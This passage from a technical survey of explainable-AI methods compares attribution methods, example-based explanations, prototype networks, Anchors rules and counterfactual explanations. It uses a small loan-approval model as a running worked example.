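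Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method is best in every neighbourhood. In the loan model, for example, the surrogate "approve = B" is right whenever at most one feature is missing but wrong for an applicant with only a clean record. Any linear model that did better for that applicant would do worse for others. They therefore advise users to choose a neighbourhood before they choose a method.

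Knowing which inputs a method was fitted to is more useful than knowing which family it belongs to. An applicant who wants to know the effect of losing one qualification needs a fit to the inputs with one feature missing. A fit to all eight inputs measures a different effect, even though both fits produce three scores.

### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

Reviewers also disagree about how to classify DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which both use the network's internals. According to Speith, McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller reverse the labels. This seems only half right, because McDermid and colleagues discuss both as variants of gradient-based methods and don't mention perturbation when describing DeepLIFT.

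Samek and Müller do separate DeepLIFT from Integrated Gradients. Their category of local perturbations covers any method that analyses how the model responds to local changes. They explicitly include gradients, which measure the response to an extremely small change, so they put Integrated Gradients in this category. They connect DeepLIFT with layer-wise relevance propagation, which they class among the methods that use the model's structure. The two papers disagree about whether the two methods belong together, but not in the way Speith describes.

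Sources also disagree about what counts as "leveraging structure". Speith gives gradients as a popular example of it, but Samek and Müller put most gradient methods in the other category. Under Speith's description, Integrated Gradients could just as well belong in the same category as DeepLIFT.

There is some basis for labelling both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients as either perturbation or gradient methods. DeepLIFT's switch from the real input to a reference is a large perturbation, but its backward pass uses the network's structure. DeepLIFT can also be written as a gradient calculation with a different slope for each neuron. Integrated Gradients computes gradients, but on a series of altered inputs.

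Marco Ancona and colleagues worked out the gradient interpretation in a 2018 paper. Covert and colleagues summarise it as showing that gradient × input, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients are all modified forms of gradient backpropagation. An ordinary gradient uses each neuron's slope at its current input. DeepLIFT's basic rule instead uses the average slope between the reference and the current input, and relevance propagation's basic rule uses the neuron's output divided by its input.

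These slopes are the same in the many networks that consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. For an active unit, both the slope and the ratio of output to input are 1, and for an inactive unit both are 0. Relevance propagation then gives the same scores as gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey state this result for networks without bias terms, the constants that a neuron adds to its signals, and it applies only to some versions of relevance propagation. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) likewise says that propagation methods reduce to gradient methods for certain choices of parameters.

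DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are harder to equate. McDermid and colleagues report that DeepLIFT is a good approximation of Integrated Gradients in most situations, and Sarpong and Commey say that the two converge as the difference between the input and the reference becomes small. With a distant reference, they can disagree even in a tiny network. This one makes the lender's eight decisions with two ReLU units:

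h = a + c − max(0, a + c − 1)

approve = max(0, b + h − 1)

For the approved applicant and a reference of all zeros, Integrated Gradients again gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. In DeepLIFT, both units have an average slope of 1/2, because each unit's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. B reaches the output through one unit, so it gets 1/2. A raises h by 1 directly, but the first unit subtracts 1/2 and the second halves the remainder, so A gets 1/4, as does C.

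Both sets of scores add up to 1, but the clean record counts four times as much as income in one set and twice as much in the other. DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope separately and then combines the averages, whereas Integrated Gradients follows all the units together as the input changes.

### How far apart such scores can be

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, ask what all attributions with certain common properties must share. They consider methods whose scores add up to the change from a reference and that give 0 to features the model ignores. The methods must also be linear, which means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. They prove that any such attribution consists of two parts:

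score for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + remainder

The first part is gradient × input, measured from the reference x′. The remainder depends on how much the model curves. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods give identical scores. For the approved applicant, the first part is 0, 1 and 0, and the remainder for Integrated Gradients is 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that the remainder has an upper limit, which grows with the curvature and the number of features. The proof also requires that a small change in the model's outputs change the scores at most in proportion. Shapley values with a fixed reference meet this condition because they depend on a limited number of outputs. Integrated Gradients doesn't, because a tiny ripple in the outputs can have a steep gradient. A similar limit still applies to it, because low curvature keeps the gradient from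 changing much along the line to the reference.

They suggest that known problems with gradient × input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector, may therefore carry over to other methods with these properties. This is most plausible where the model is nearly linear. If the model curves sharply, the remainder can be larger than the part the methods share, in which case the theorem is little help in predicting whether their scores will agree.

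## Nearest neighbours, prototypes and other examples

Attribution methods explain a decision feature by feature, whereas example-based explanations show the user a whole case or a recognisable part of one. The lender could show the approved applicant the file of the most similar past customer, the file of a typical customer, or an unusual file that the typical ones don't represent. For a photograph, a program can also show a single part, such as a bird's head, beside a similar part of a training image. Each kind of example is chosen by a different rule, and a user who sees only the example usually can't tell which rule was used.

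### The nearest past case

The simplest rule is a nearest-neighbour search. The program measures the distance between the case in question and every training case, and returns the closest one or the closest few. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance:

distance(x, x′) = √[(x₁ − x′₁)² + (x₂ − x′₂)² + …]

Suppose the lender has files on three past applicants, with the features in the order A (high income), B (no past default) and C (long employment):

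- (1, 1, 0), approved
- (0, 1, 1), approved
- (1, 0, 1), refused

The current applicant is (1, 1, 1), so each file differs from the application in one feature and is at a distance of 1. Distance alone doesn't determine which file to show, yet the choice affects what the applicant learns. Showing the refused customer's file as a "similar case" would be confusing, because people expect such a case to support the decision. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) call this a major issue in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that take their examples from the training data. They note that search methods don't always check whether the prediction for the example matches the one being explained.

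If the lender considers only approved customers, two files remain, and they are still equally close. Showing only (1, 1, 0) might suggest that the high income was essential, and showing only (0, 1, 1) might suggest the same about employment. Showing both would be better, because the clean record is the only qualification that both customers share with the applicant.

A more basic problem is that this distance compares only the inputs, so the same files would come out nearest whatever model the lender used. Poché and colleagues describe three ways to make the distance depend on the model. One is to give more weight to differences in features that affect the model's output more. Another, which Kenny and Keane proposed, is to compute an attribution for every case and compare the attributions. The third, which Caruana and colleagues suggested, is to measure distance in the model's internal representation,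 using the values in a neural network's last hidden layer.

The loan model can illustrate all three. The internal representation comes from the small network in the comparison of DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients. Its last unit receives only two values, b and h, where h is 1 if the applicant has a high income or long employment.

| Distance from the applicant | (1, 1, 0), approved | (0, 1, 1), approved | (1, 0, 1), refused |
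|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, on the inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted by the applicant's Integrated Gradients scores | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Between the Integrated Gradients scores of the two cases | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Between the values b and h inside the network | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three model-based distances move the refused customer further away, and they can also reverse which of two files is nearer. Suppose a different applicant is (1, 1, 0) and the lender's only files are (0, 1, 1), approved, and (1, 0, 0), refused. The refused customer is nearer on the inputs, differing from the applicant in one input while the approved customer differs in two. Inside the network, the approved customer is at distance 0 and the refused customer at distance 1, because the network treats income and employment as interchangeable.

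The network's choice reflects the model better but may be harder to follow. The applicant would see a customer with a low income and long employment, the opposite of their own situation, and might wonder what the two had in common. Poché and colleagues mention a similar problem with images, where a person may think two red, round objects are similar because of their colour when the model has compared their shapes. They also warn that the nearest case can still be far away when data is sparse, and they find no agreement on which distance measure is best.

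### Typical and atypical cases

Unlike a nearest neighbour, which helps explain one decision, a prototype can summarise a whole dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey how varied a dataset is. People who see only typical cases tend to over-generalise, so the paper's method, MMD-critic, also selects "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly.

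The method relies on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections of data differ. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two cases. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If x stands for the cases in the dataset and z for the prototypes, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, z) + average k(z, z′)

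The averages run over all pairs, including each case paired with itself.

- The average of k(x, x′) is the similarity of the data to itself. It doesn't depend on the prototypes, so it plays no part in choosing them.
- The average of k(x, z) is the similarity between the data and the prototypes. Because of the minus sign, prototypes from crowded regions of the data lower the total.
- The average of k(z, z′) is the similarity of the prototypes to each other. It raises the total when they are redundant.

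In journal-club slides about the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the parts that depend on the prototypes "relevancy" and "redundancy". The program starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that most increases relevancy minus redundancy. If the kernel meets certain conditions, this step-by-step search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

Suppose the lender has nine customer files, four of the kind (1, 1, 0), four of the kind (0, 1, 1) and one of the kind (1, 0, 1). Identical files have a similarity of 1, which halves with each feature that differs. Files of different kinds differ in two features, so their similarity is 1/4, and the average similarity of the data to itself is 5/9.

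| Prototypes | Similarity to the data | Similarity to each other | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (1, 1, 0) | 7/12 | 1 | 7/18 |
| Two of the kind (1, 1, 0) | 7/12 | 1 | 7/18 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | 11/24 | 5/8 | 19/72 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | 7/12 | 5/8 | 1/72 |

A second customer of the same kind is redundant, so the best pair has one customer from each large group.

To find criticisms, the program computes a "witness function" for each remaining case:

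witness(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A value far from 0 means that the prototypes misrepresent how common such cases are. For the refused customer the value is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and for the approved ones it is 7/12 − 5/8 = −1/24. The method selects the case whose value is furthest from 0, regardless of sign, so the refused customer becomes the criticism. When it selects several criticisms, a further term favours sets whose members differ from each other.

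The results are easier to appreciate with photographs. Jitkrittum reproduces the paper's criticisms for two breeds of dog, which include a black-and-white picture and dogs in costumes. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), Bodria and colleagues applied the method to a set of small photographs. The criticisms included many aeroplanes on a white background, from which they inferred that most aeroplanes in the collection are in the sky.

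That describes the photographs, not any model. Likewise, the calculation in the loan example used neither the lender's model nor its decisions, so it would have selected the same three customers if the lender had approved everyone. Poché and colleagues therefore separate methods that summarise data from two other uses of prototypes. A developer can run a trained model on the prototypes and criticisms to look for weaknesses, or select them in the model's internal representation. The software described on DEEL's page *MMDCritic* offers the second option. The two groups of approved customers coincide in the values b and h, so a single prototype represents both. Prototypes can also be part of the model itself, which then classifies each new case by its similarity to them.

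### Where reviewers draw the boundaries

Guidotti and colleagues describe prototype selection as returning a very similar example, but in the same entry they define a prototype as an object that represents a set of similar cases. These two definitions can select different examples. For instance, someone with an unusual combination of qualifications may have a nearest neighbour who is just as unusual and represents hardly anyone.

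Nauta and colleagues use "prototypes" even more broadly. Their category includes nearest neighbours, parts of images and influential training cases (those that most affected what the model learned), as well as concepts and criticisms. Criticisms are an odd fit, since the category is for "representative examples" and a criticism is a case that the prototypes fail to represent. Bodria and colleagues also use the term broadly. They describe influence functions, a technique for finding influential training cases, as another way to build prototypes.

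*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey of medical AI, redefines prototypes as cases that the model predicts well and criticisms as cases that it predicts badly. It names MMD-critic as a method for finding them, but MMD-critic selects common cases and poorly represented ones, whether or not a model gets them right. If the lender's model never makes a mistake, the refused customer is a criticism by Kim and colleagues' definition but a prototype by the survey's.

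Poché and colleagues divide examples more finely, by how they relate to the case being explained, the dataset or the model. The table applies these divisions to the lender's files and lists criticisms in a separate row.

| Kind of example | Selection rule | In the lender's files |
|---|---|---|
| Similar example | The nearest case, ideally with the same output | (1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1) |
| Counterfactual | The nearest case with a different output | (1, 0, 1) |
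| Semi-factual | The farthest case with the same output | (1, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1) |
| Influential example | The case whose absence from training would change the model most | Depends on how the lender trained the model |
| Prototype | A case that represents many others | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) |
| Criticism | A case that the prototypes represent badly | (1, 0, 1) |
| Concept | Cases, or parts of them, with a recognisable element in common | All files with a clean record |

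The same file can serve as several kinds of explanation. As a similar example, (1, 1, 0) shows the applicant that the lender has approved someone like them before. As a semi-factual, it shows that they would have got the loan even without long employment. As a prototype, it shows that the lender has many such customers. Sorting explanations by output works fairly well for scores and trees, but it can't separate these three because the applicant receives the same file each time. They differ only in the rule used to select the file, so the lender has to state that rule.

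### Networks that classify by comparing parts

Prototypes have a different role in ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network" that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed for photographs. They trained one version to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each of which describes mainly one region.
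2. The model compares these 49 vectors with its prototypes, which are also vectors, ten for each species. It converts the squared distance d² into a similarity, log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where ε is a very small number that keeps the result finite.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. It multiplies these by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. In the early stages of training, the weight is 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

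One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Under the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Prototypes begin as abstract vectors, which training adjusts along with the network's other parameters. The training objective also favours prototypes that are close to parts of their own species and far from parts of others. The training procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same species, so that every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. Unlike MMD-critic's, this selection rule favours parts that help to tell the species apart, even if they are not typical of the dataset.

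A user sees the new photograph with a heatmap on it, the matching part of a training photograph, the similarity and the weight. ProtoPNet is therefore a built-in, example-based method that produces both heatmaps and scores. Chen and colleagues stress that it is built-in because it uses the comparisons to classify. They contrast it with post-hoc saliency maps, which in their view don't explain how a network reaches its decisions.

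ProtoTree arranges such prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether the photograph contains a certain part, and the degree of similarity determines the route through the tree to a species. Nauta and colleagues list ProtoTree under both decision trees and prototypes in their table of explanation types, which is reasonable because it is a tree built from image parts. They could also have listed it under heatmaps, since it displays its matches on the image.

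### Whether the heatmap marks the right part

The comparison is built into ProtoPNet, but the classifier never uses the heatmap, which the program draws by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. The program then puts a box around the highest values. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) warns that any gradual change of colour is probably an artefact of the enlargement. A more serious problem is that a convolutional network repeatedly combines neighbouring regions, so the vector in one cell can depend on pixels far outside its square.

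Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, compared the default heatmaps of both models with SmoothGrad multiplied by the input and with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for these networks. Both alternatives trace the similarity back through the network. For each method, they removed the pixels it marked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained. On their scale, 200 means that nothing was lost. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the default heatmaps scored 196 and PRP scored 153, so removing the pixels marked by the default heatmaps barely reduced the similarity.

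They also counted how often the marked pixels lay almost entirely outside the bird. In each cell, the first number is for the prototypes and the second for the matching parts of new photographs. ResNet50 and VGG19 are the convolutional networks inside the models.

| Model | Default heatmap | SmoothGrad × input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 35.4%, 51.9% | 8.7%, 14.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
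| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 2.0%, 8.8% | 1.0%, 6.1% | 1.3%, 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4%, 23.3% | 11.35%, 19.9% | 10.0%, 16.6% |

PRP attributes almost all of ProtoTree's matches to the bird, whereas the default heatmaps often place the same matches on the branches behind it, which suggests that ProtoTree recognises birds by their background. The difference is much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped its photographs around the bird, leaving less background to mark by mistake. With VGG19, PRP still places a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes on the background, so the default heatmaps do not account for all of the apparent bias.

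The default heatmap can also hide a bias. *This looks more like that* (2021), the paper that introduced PRP, describes a ProtoPNet that identified a horse partly by the lower left corner of a photograph. That corner contained grass and a line of text, and the default heatmap didn't show which mattered. PRP gave high relevance to parts of the text.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only the pixels outside the box. If the box contained everything that produced the match, the similarity would stay the same. In one of their examples it fell by 75%. Of the four models they compared, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on all but one measure, while a later design, TesNet, was the least vulnerable. Their program searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary differences in the background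 would presumably have less effect. The test still shows that the match can depend on information outside the box.

The two groups also propose different remedies. Xu-Darme and colleagues leave the model unchanged and replace the heatmap. Sacha and colleagues train the model to give the same similarities when its input is only the part inside the box, and they also cover random parts of the training images. All four models improved on the new measures and their accuracy became more stable, but the additional pass through the network increased training time by about 40%. Someone who has to explain a model already in use can only improve the heatmap, but retraining goes further because it makes the match itself more local.

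### Why two parts count as similar

A correct heatmap doesn't explain why the model found two parts similar. The network might have compared their colour, shape or texture, or something people have no word for. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes changing one property of the image at a time, such as hue or shape, and recording how much the similarity changes. This is a post-hoc perturbation method that explains part of a built-in explanation. Xu-Darme and colleagues think that it can help, but that some similarities remain unintelligible. They conclude that prototype networks aren't really explainable by design, because basing a decision on distances in an internal representation doesn't guarantee that people can interpret it.

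In the most recent survey, *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reach a similar verdict after reviewing 53 papers on part-prototype networks from 2019 to 2025, 42 of them about images. They consider the quality and number of the prototypes the main unsolved problem, and they write that these models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice". ProtoTree, for instance, can give parts that look quite different to people similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993, out of a maximum of 1. Retraining the same design can also produce different prototypes. There is no agreed way to measure the quality of the explanations, and tests with experts on real tasks are rare.

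The survey also lists attempts to solve these problems:

- PIP-Net allows species to share prototypes, limits how many it uses, and can decline to classify an image that contains none of them.
- ProtoConcepts represents each prototype by several image parts, so that users can look for what the parts have in common.
- LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture.
- ProtoPFaith replaces the enlarged grid with a Shapley value for each pixel.

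ProtoPFaith makes classification harder still, because it uses feature removal to draw a heatmap of an example-based explanation that is built into the model.

Prototypes can help reveal a model's faults. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net for skin lesions that learned sensible prototypes of benign and malignant lesions, but also a prototype of coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor would recognise at once that the patches have nothing to do with the disease. ProtoPDebug lets people flag such prototypes and retrains the model to avoid them, but the model can become less accurate if reviewers reject useful features that look wrong to them.

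## Decision rules and counterfactual explanations

A decision rule states which features are enough for a certain answer. It is more explicit than a past customer's file, which leaves the applicant to work out why the case is relevant. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different answer. Most taxonomies classify rules and counterfactuals separately, but under strict definitions, all the minimal changes that would reverse a decision can be worked out from all the minimal rules for it, and vice versa.

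### Three kinds of rule-based explanation

A model can itself consist of rules. The lender's model, for example, approves a loan if B (no past default) holds and at least one of A (high income) and C (long employment) holds. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, distinguishes two forms of larger rule models. A decision list checks its rules in order and applies the first one that fits. A decision set has no order, so an input may fit two rules that give different answers, or no rule at all.

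People also call an explanation rule-based when its rules imitate a whole model of another kind. An early example is Trepan, which builds decision trees that imitate neural networks. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) object that a simple imitation can't capture everything a complex model does, and that users can't tell where it fails. They propose rules that each explain a single prediction and apply only to inputs that meet their conditions.

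In the loan example, the lender's own rule gives a decision for all eight kinds of applicant. The surrogate "approve = B", drawn as a tree with one question, matches that decision for seven of them. A rule explaining the approved applicant's result could be that the lender approves anyone with a clean record and a high income. This rule covers two kinds of applicant, is right about both, and does not apply to the other six.

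Some rules don't fit any of these descriptions. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) takes rules from the paths of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. These rules are part of the model, not an imitation of it, but no single rule determines the output. The tool counts how many rules use each range of a feature and displays the counts next to SHAP and LIME scores. In case studies on credit and weather data, the counts and scores sometimes conflicted. That doesn't mean either was wrong, since the counts ignore how many cases pass through each rule.

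### How Anchors finds a rule

An anchor is a set of conditions that are true of the case in question and almost guarantee the model's output, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a rule R by two numbers:

precision(R) = share of the inputs satisfying R that get the same output as the case

coverage(R) = share of all inputs that satisfy R

The user sets a minimum precision, which was 0.95 in the paper's examples. Among the rules that reach it, the method looks for the one with the highest coverage. It estimates precision from samples, so it only requires that the rule reach the minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user also chooses. The search works as follows:

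1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the case.
3. Generate altered inputs that satisfy each candidate, run the model on them and estimate the candidate's precision. Candidates that are hard to rank get more samples.
4. Keep the most precise candidates, ten in the paper's experiments.
5. If the method is confident enough that a candidate reaches the minimum precision, count it as an anchor, and remember the anchor with the highest coverage.
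6. Add another condition to the remaining candidates and repeat, dropping any with lower coverage than the best anchor so far.

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the candidates for the approved applicant have these values:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 1 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1/4 |
| A and C | 1/2 | 1/4 |
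| B and C | 1 | 1/4 |

Two rules reach a precision of 0.95 with equal coverage, and the applicant would see only one of them. If the minimum precision were 0.7, the clean record alone would be an anchor.

The precisions equal the average outputs when features are removed by averaging. For tabular data, Anchors holds the features in the rule fixed and draws the rest of the row from the data, which is the removal method that Janzing and colleagues defend. Anchors is therefore also a feature removal method, and it summarizes the result as a rule.

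Because of this sampling, an anchor depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose 98% of the customers in the lender's data have a high income or long employment. "No past default" then has a precision of 0.98 and counts as an anchor, even though the lender refuses everyone with no past default who has neither a high income nor long employment.

The name also covers more than one procedure. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing the missing words of a text with similar words, but *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes a version that inserts a placeholder. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard program for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the original goal but speeds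 up the search by reusing and transforming earlier rules.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on new cases, using three datasets and three kinds of model. Where an anchor applied, its prediction matched the model's in 93% to almost 100% of cases on average. LIME's linear models, applied to every case, matched the model's predictions in 66% to 81%. However, anchors have low coverage, with the average anchor applying to between 1% and 29% of new cases. Cases near a decision boundary need especially narrow rules. For one income prediction that the model made with a probability of only 57%, the anchor had nine conditions.

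The paper also includes a study with 26 students. After seeing one explanation of an income prediction, students with anchors predicted the model's answers without error, compared with 68% accuracy for students with LIME. However, students with anchors made predictions for 43% of the cases, while those with LIME did so for 89%. On data about people released from prison, accuracy was about 98% with either method.

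### Rules that hold for every input

Marques-Silva objects to sampled explanations because the same explanation can fit both an approval and a refusal, as "no past default" did in the example with 98% of customers. The alternative is a logically sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation. Two groups developed the idea independently in the late 2010s, one with Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva and the other with Adnan Darwiche. A set of features S is sufficient for the output that the model f gives to a case v if

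for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

The set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is left out. For the approved applicant, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {B, C}.

A program can find such a set by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one by one. Each time, a logic solver searches for an input that matches the applicant on the remaining features but gets a different output. With A dropped, the solver finds no such input, so A stays out. With B also dropped, it finds a refused applicant with long employment and a past default, so the program restores B. With A and C dropped, it finds a refused applicant with only a clean record, so the program restores C too. The result is {B, C}. Trying C first would have given {A, B}.

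Logically sufficient reasons for different outputs can never apply to the same input, because the model would have to give two outputs for it. But Ribeiro and colleagues admit that two anchors for different outputs can apply to the same input, though they think this is unlikely.

In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) set a target precision of 0.9 for anchors on 100 inputs from a German credit dataset, and 14% of the anchors fell short. That isn't far from the 10% chance of missing the target that their setting of δ = 0.1 allows each anchor. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), all the anchors exceeded their minimum precision of 0.95. In the same comparison, PyXAI, a program that computes logically sufficient reasons, almost always reached a precision of exactly 1.

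The stronger guarantee requires a logical description of the model, so the approach is model-specific, whereas Anchors needs only inputs and outputs. The guarantee also covers inputs that never occur, which can make explanations longer than necessary. If everyone with a clean record also had a high income or long employment, B would be enough in practice, but the solver would still add A or C unless someone specified which combinations were impossible.

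The computation can also be hard. Marques-Silva reports fast algorithms for decision trees and several other models, and argues that modern solvers can usually solve the problem even where it is hard in theory.

Models that people consider transparent can also benefit from this kind of explanation. In one of Marques-Silva's examples, a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions checks five squares before reaching its answer, but two are enough to guarantee that answer. The path through the tree is a correct explanation with three unnecessary conditions. In general, the number of unnecessary conditions can grow without limit as features are added.

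Another example is a decision list that identifies dolphins:

- If the animal has gills, answer no.
- Otherwise, if it has many teeth, answer yes.
- Otherwise, if its length is 4, answer no.
- Otherwise, answer yes.

For an animal with no gills, few teeth and a length of 5, the last rule applies, but that rule is just "otherwise". The minimal sufficient reason, that the animal has no gills and its length is 5, is more informative. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) generalises such reasons to allow a set of values for each feature. Here the length could be 3 or 5, so the explanation becomes "no gills and any length except 4".

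### Defining a counterfactual explanation

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, introduced the best-known definition. The explanation names some features and their current values, and gives other values that would have led to a different output if everything else had stayed the same. The change should be as small as possible. To find it, the program keeps the model f fixed and searches for a new input x′ that solves

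min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The squared term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the distance penalises large changes to x. In practice, the program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

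d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much the feature typically varies in the data. Dividing by it allows larger changes in features that vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. The formula needs an adjustment for yes-or-no features, because their MAD is 0 whenever more than half of the applicants have the same value. For the loan model, it is simpler to count how many features change. The nearest refused input is then (1, 0, 1), which differs from the approved applicant only in having a past default.

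The paper's main example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one student with a high prediction, ordinary squared distance gave an impossible earlier grade of −1.6. The distance above gave an exam score of 32.4 instead of the student's actual 48.

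For the two black students in the example, the counterfactual changed race as well as the exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race. For example, the counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, although they came from the same network.

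A counterfactual can be correct but useless to the person who receives it. The customer (1, 0, 1) would learn that the lender would have approved them without the default, which they can't undo. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals in such cases, but that wouldn't help here because every approval requires a clean record.

The search for a counterfactual is almost the same as one researchers already used to fool image networks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture that changes the network's answer. It is often barely visible, and the altered picture may not resemble anything a camera would produce. A counterfactual therefore has to be plausible as well as close to the original.

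### Four answers to where counterfactuals belong

Speith cites counterfactuals as a case where taxonomies disagree completely. Belle and Papantonis class them as local explanations, although they discuss them under simplification. Speith proposes putting them under feature relevance, since they indicate which inputs would have to change for the decision to be different. The table compares these labels with the positions of McDermid and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues.

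| Label | Who uses it | What it captures for the approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Local explanation | Belle and Papantonis | The explanation concerns one decision |
| Example-based | McDermid and colleagues | It can take the form of a whole file, (1, 0, 1) |
| Feature relevance | Speith | It picks out the repayment record |
| No separate type | Nauta and colleagues | It answers "Why approved and not refused?", in a form that other explanations also use |

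The labels don't contradict each other, because they describe different aspects of an explanation, namely its scope, its form, its content and the question it answers. "Local" is the least informative, because it applies equally to an anchor and a list of SHAP scores. "Feature relevance" is the easiest to misread, because a single counterfactual doesn't rank the features. The list of changes for (1, 0, 1) omits income and employment, even though losing both would also have led to a refusal.

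A set of counterfactuals can be turned into feature scores, which gives Speith's label some support. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses counterfactuals as the reference inputs for Shapley values. With (1, 0, 1) as the only reference, A, B and C score 0, 1 and 0. Averaging over two references, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Counting how often each feature changes, with a change counted as half when two features change together, gives the same scores. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that the two approaches are equivalent whenever the counterfactuals meet certain conditions.

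Anchors has also been classified in several ways. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call it rule-based, while Marques-Silva calls it a feature selection method because it identifies the features that matter for a prediction. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, list it with counterfactuals and prototypes as an example-based method, even though they describe its output as if-then rules. Their example-based category includes methods that alter samples, which Anchors does to estimate precision. But LIME also alters samples, and they classify it as feature-based. An applicant who receives an anchor never sees the altered samples, so "example-based" is the hardest of the three labels to justify.

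An anchor can also be converted into feature scores. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) scores each feature by the share of the data that its condition excludes. If all kinds of applicant are equally common, the scores for "A and B" are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If 90% of applicants had clean records, B's score would drop to 1/10, although the model would depend on it just as much. The scores therefore partly measure how rare a value is, even though they look like other feature scores.

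### How rules and counterfactuals determine each other

The counterpart of a minimal sufficient set is a minimal set of features whose change can reverse the decision. Marques-Silva calls it a contrastive explanation. Unlike a counterfactual, it names only the features and not their new values, but a yes-or-no feature has only one other value to take. For the approved applicant, there are two of each:

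| Family | Sets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A, B} and {B, C} | A clean record guarantees approval if combined with a high income or long employment |
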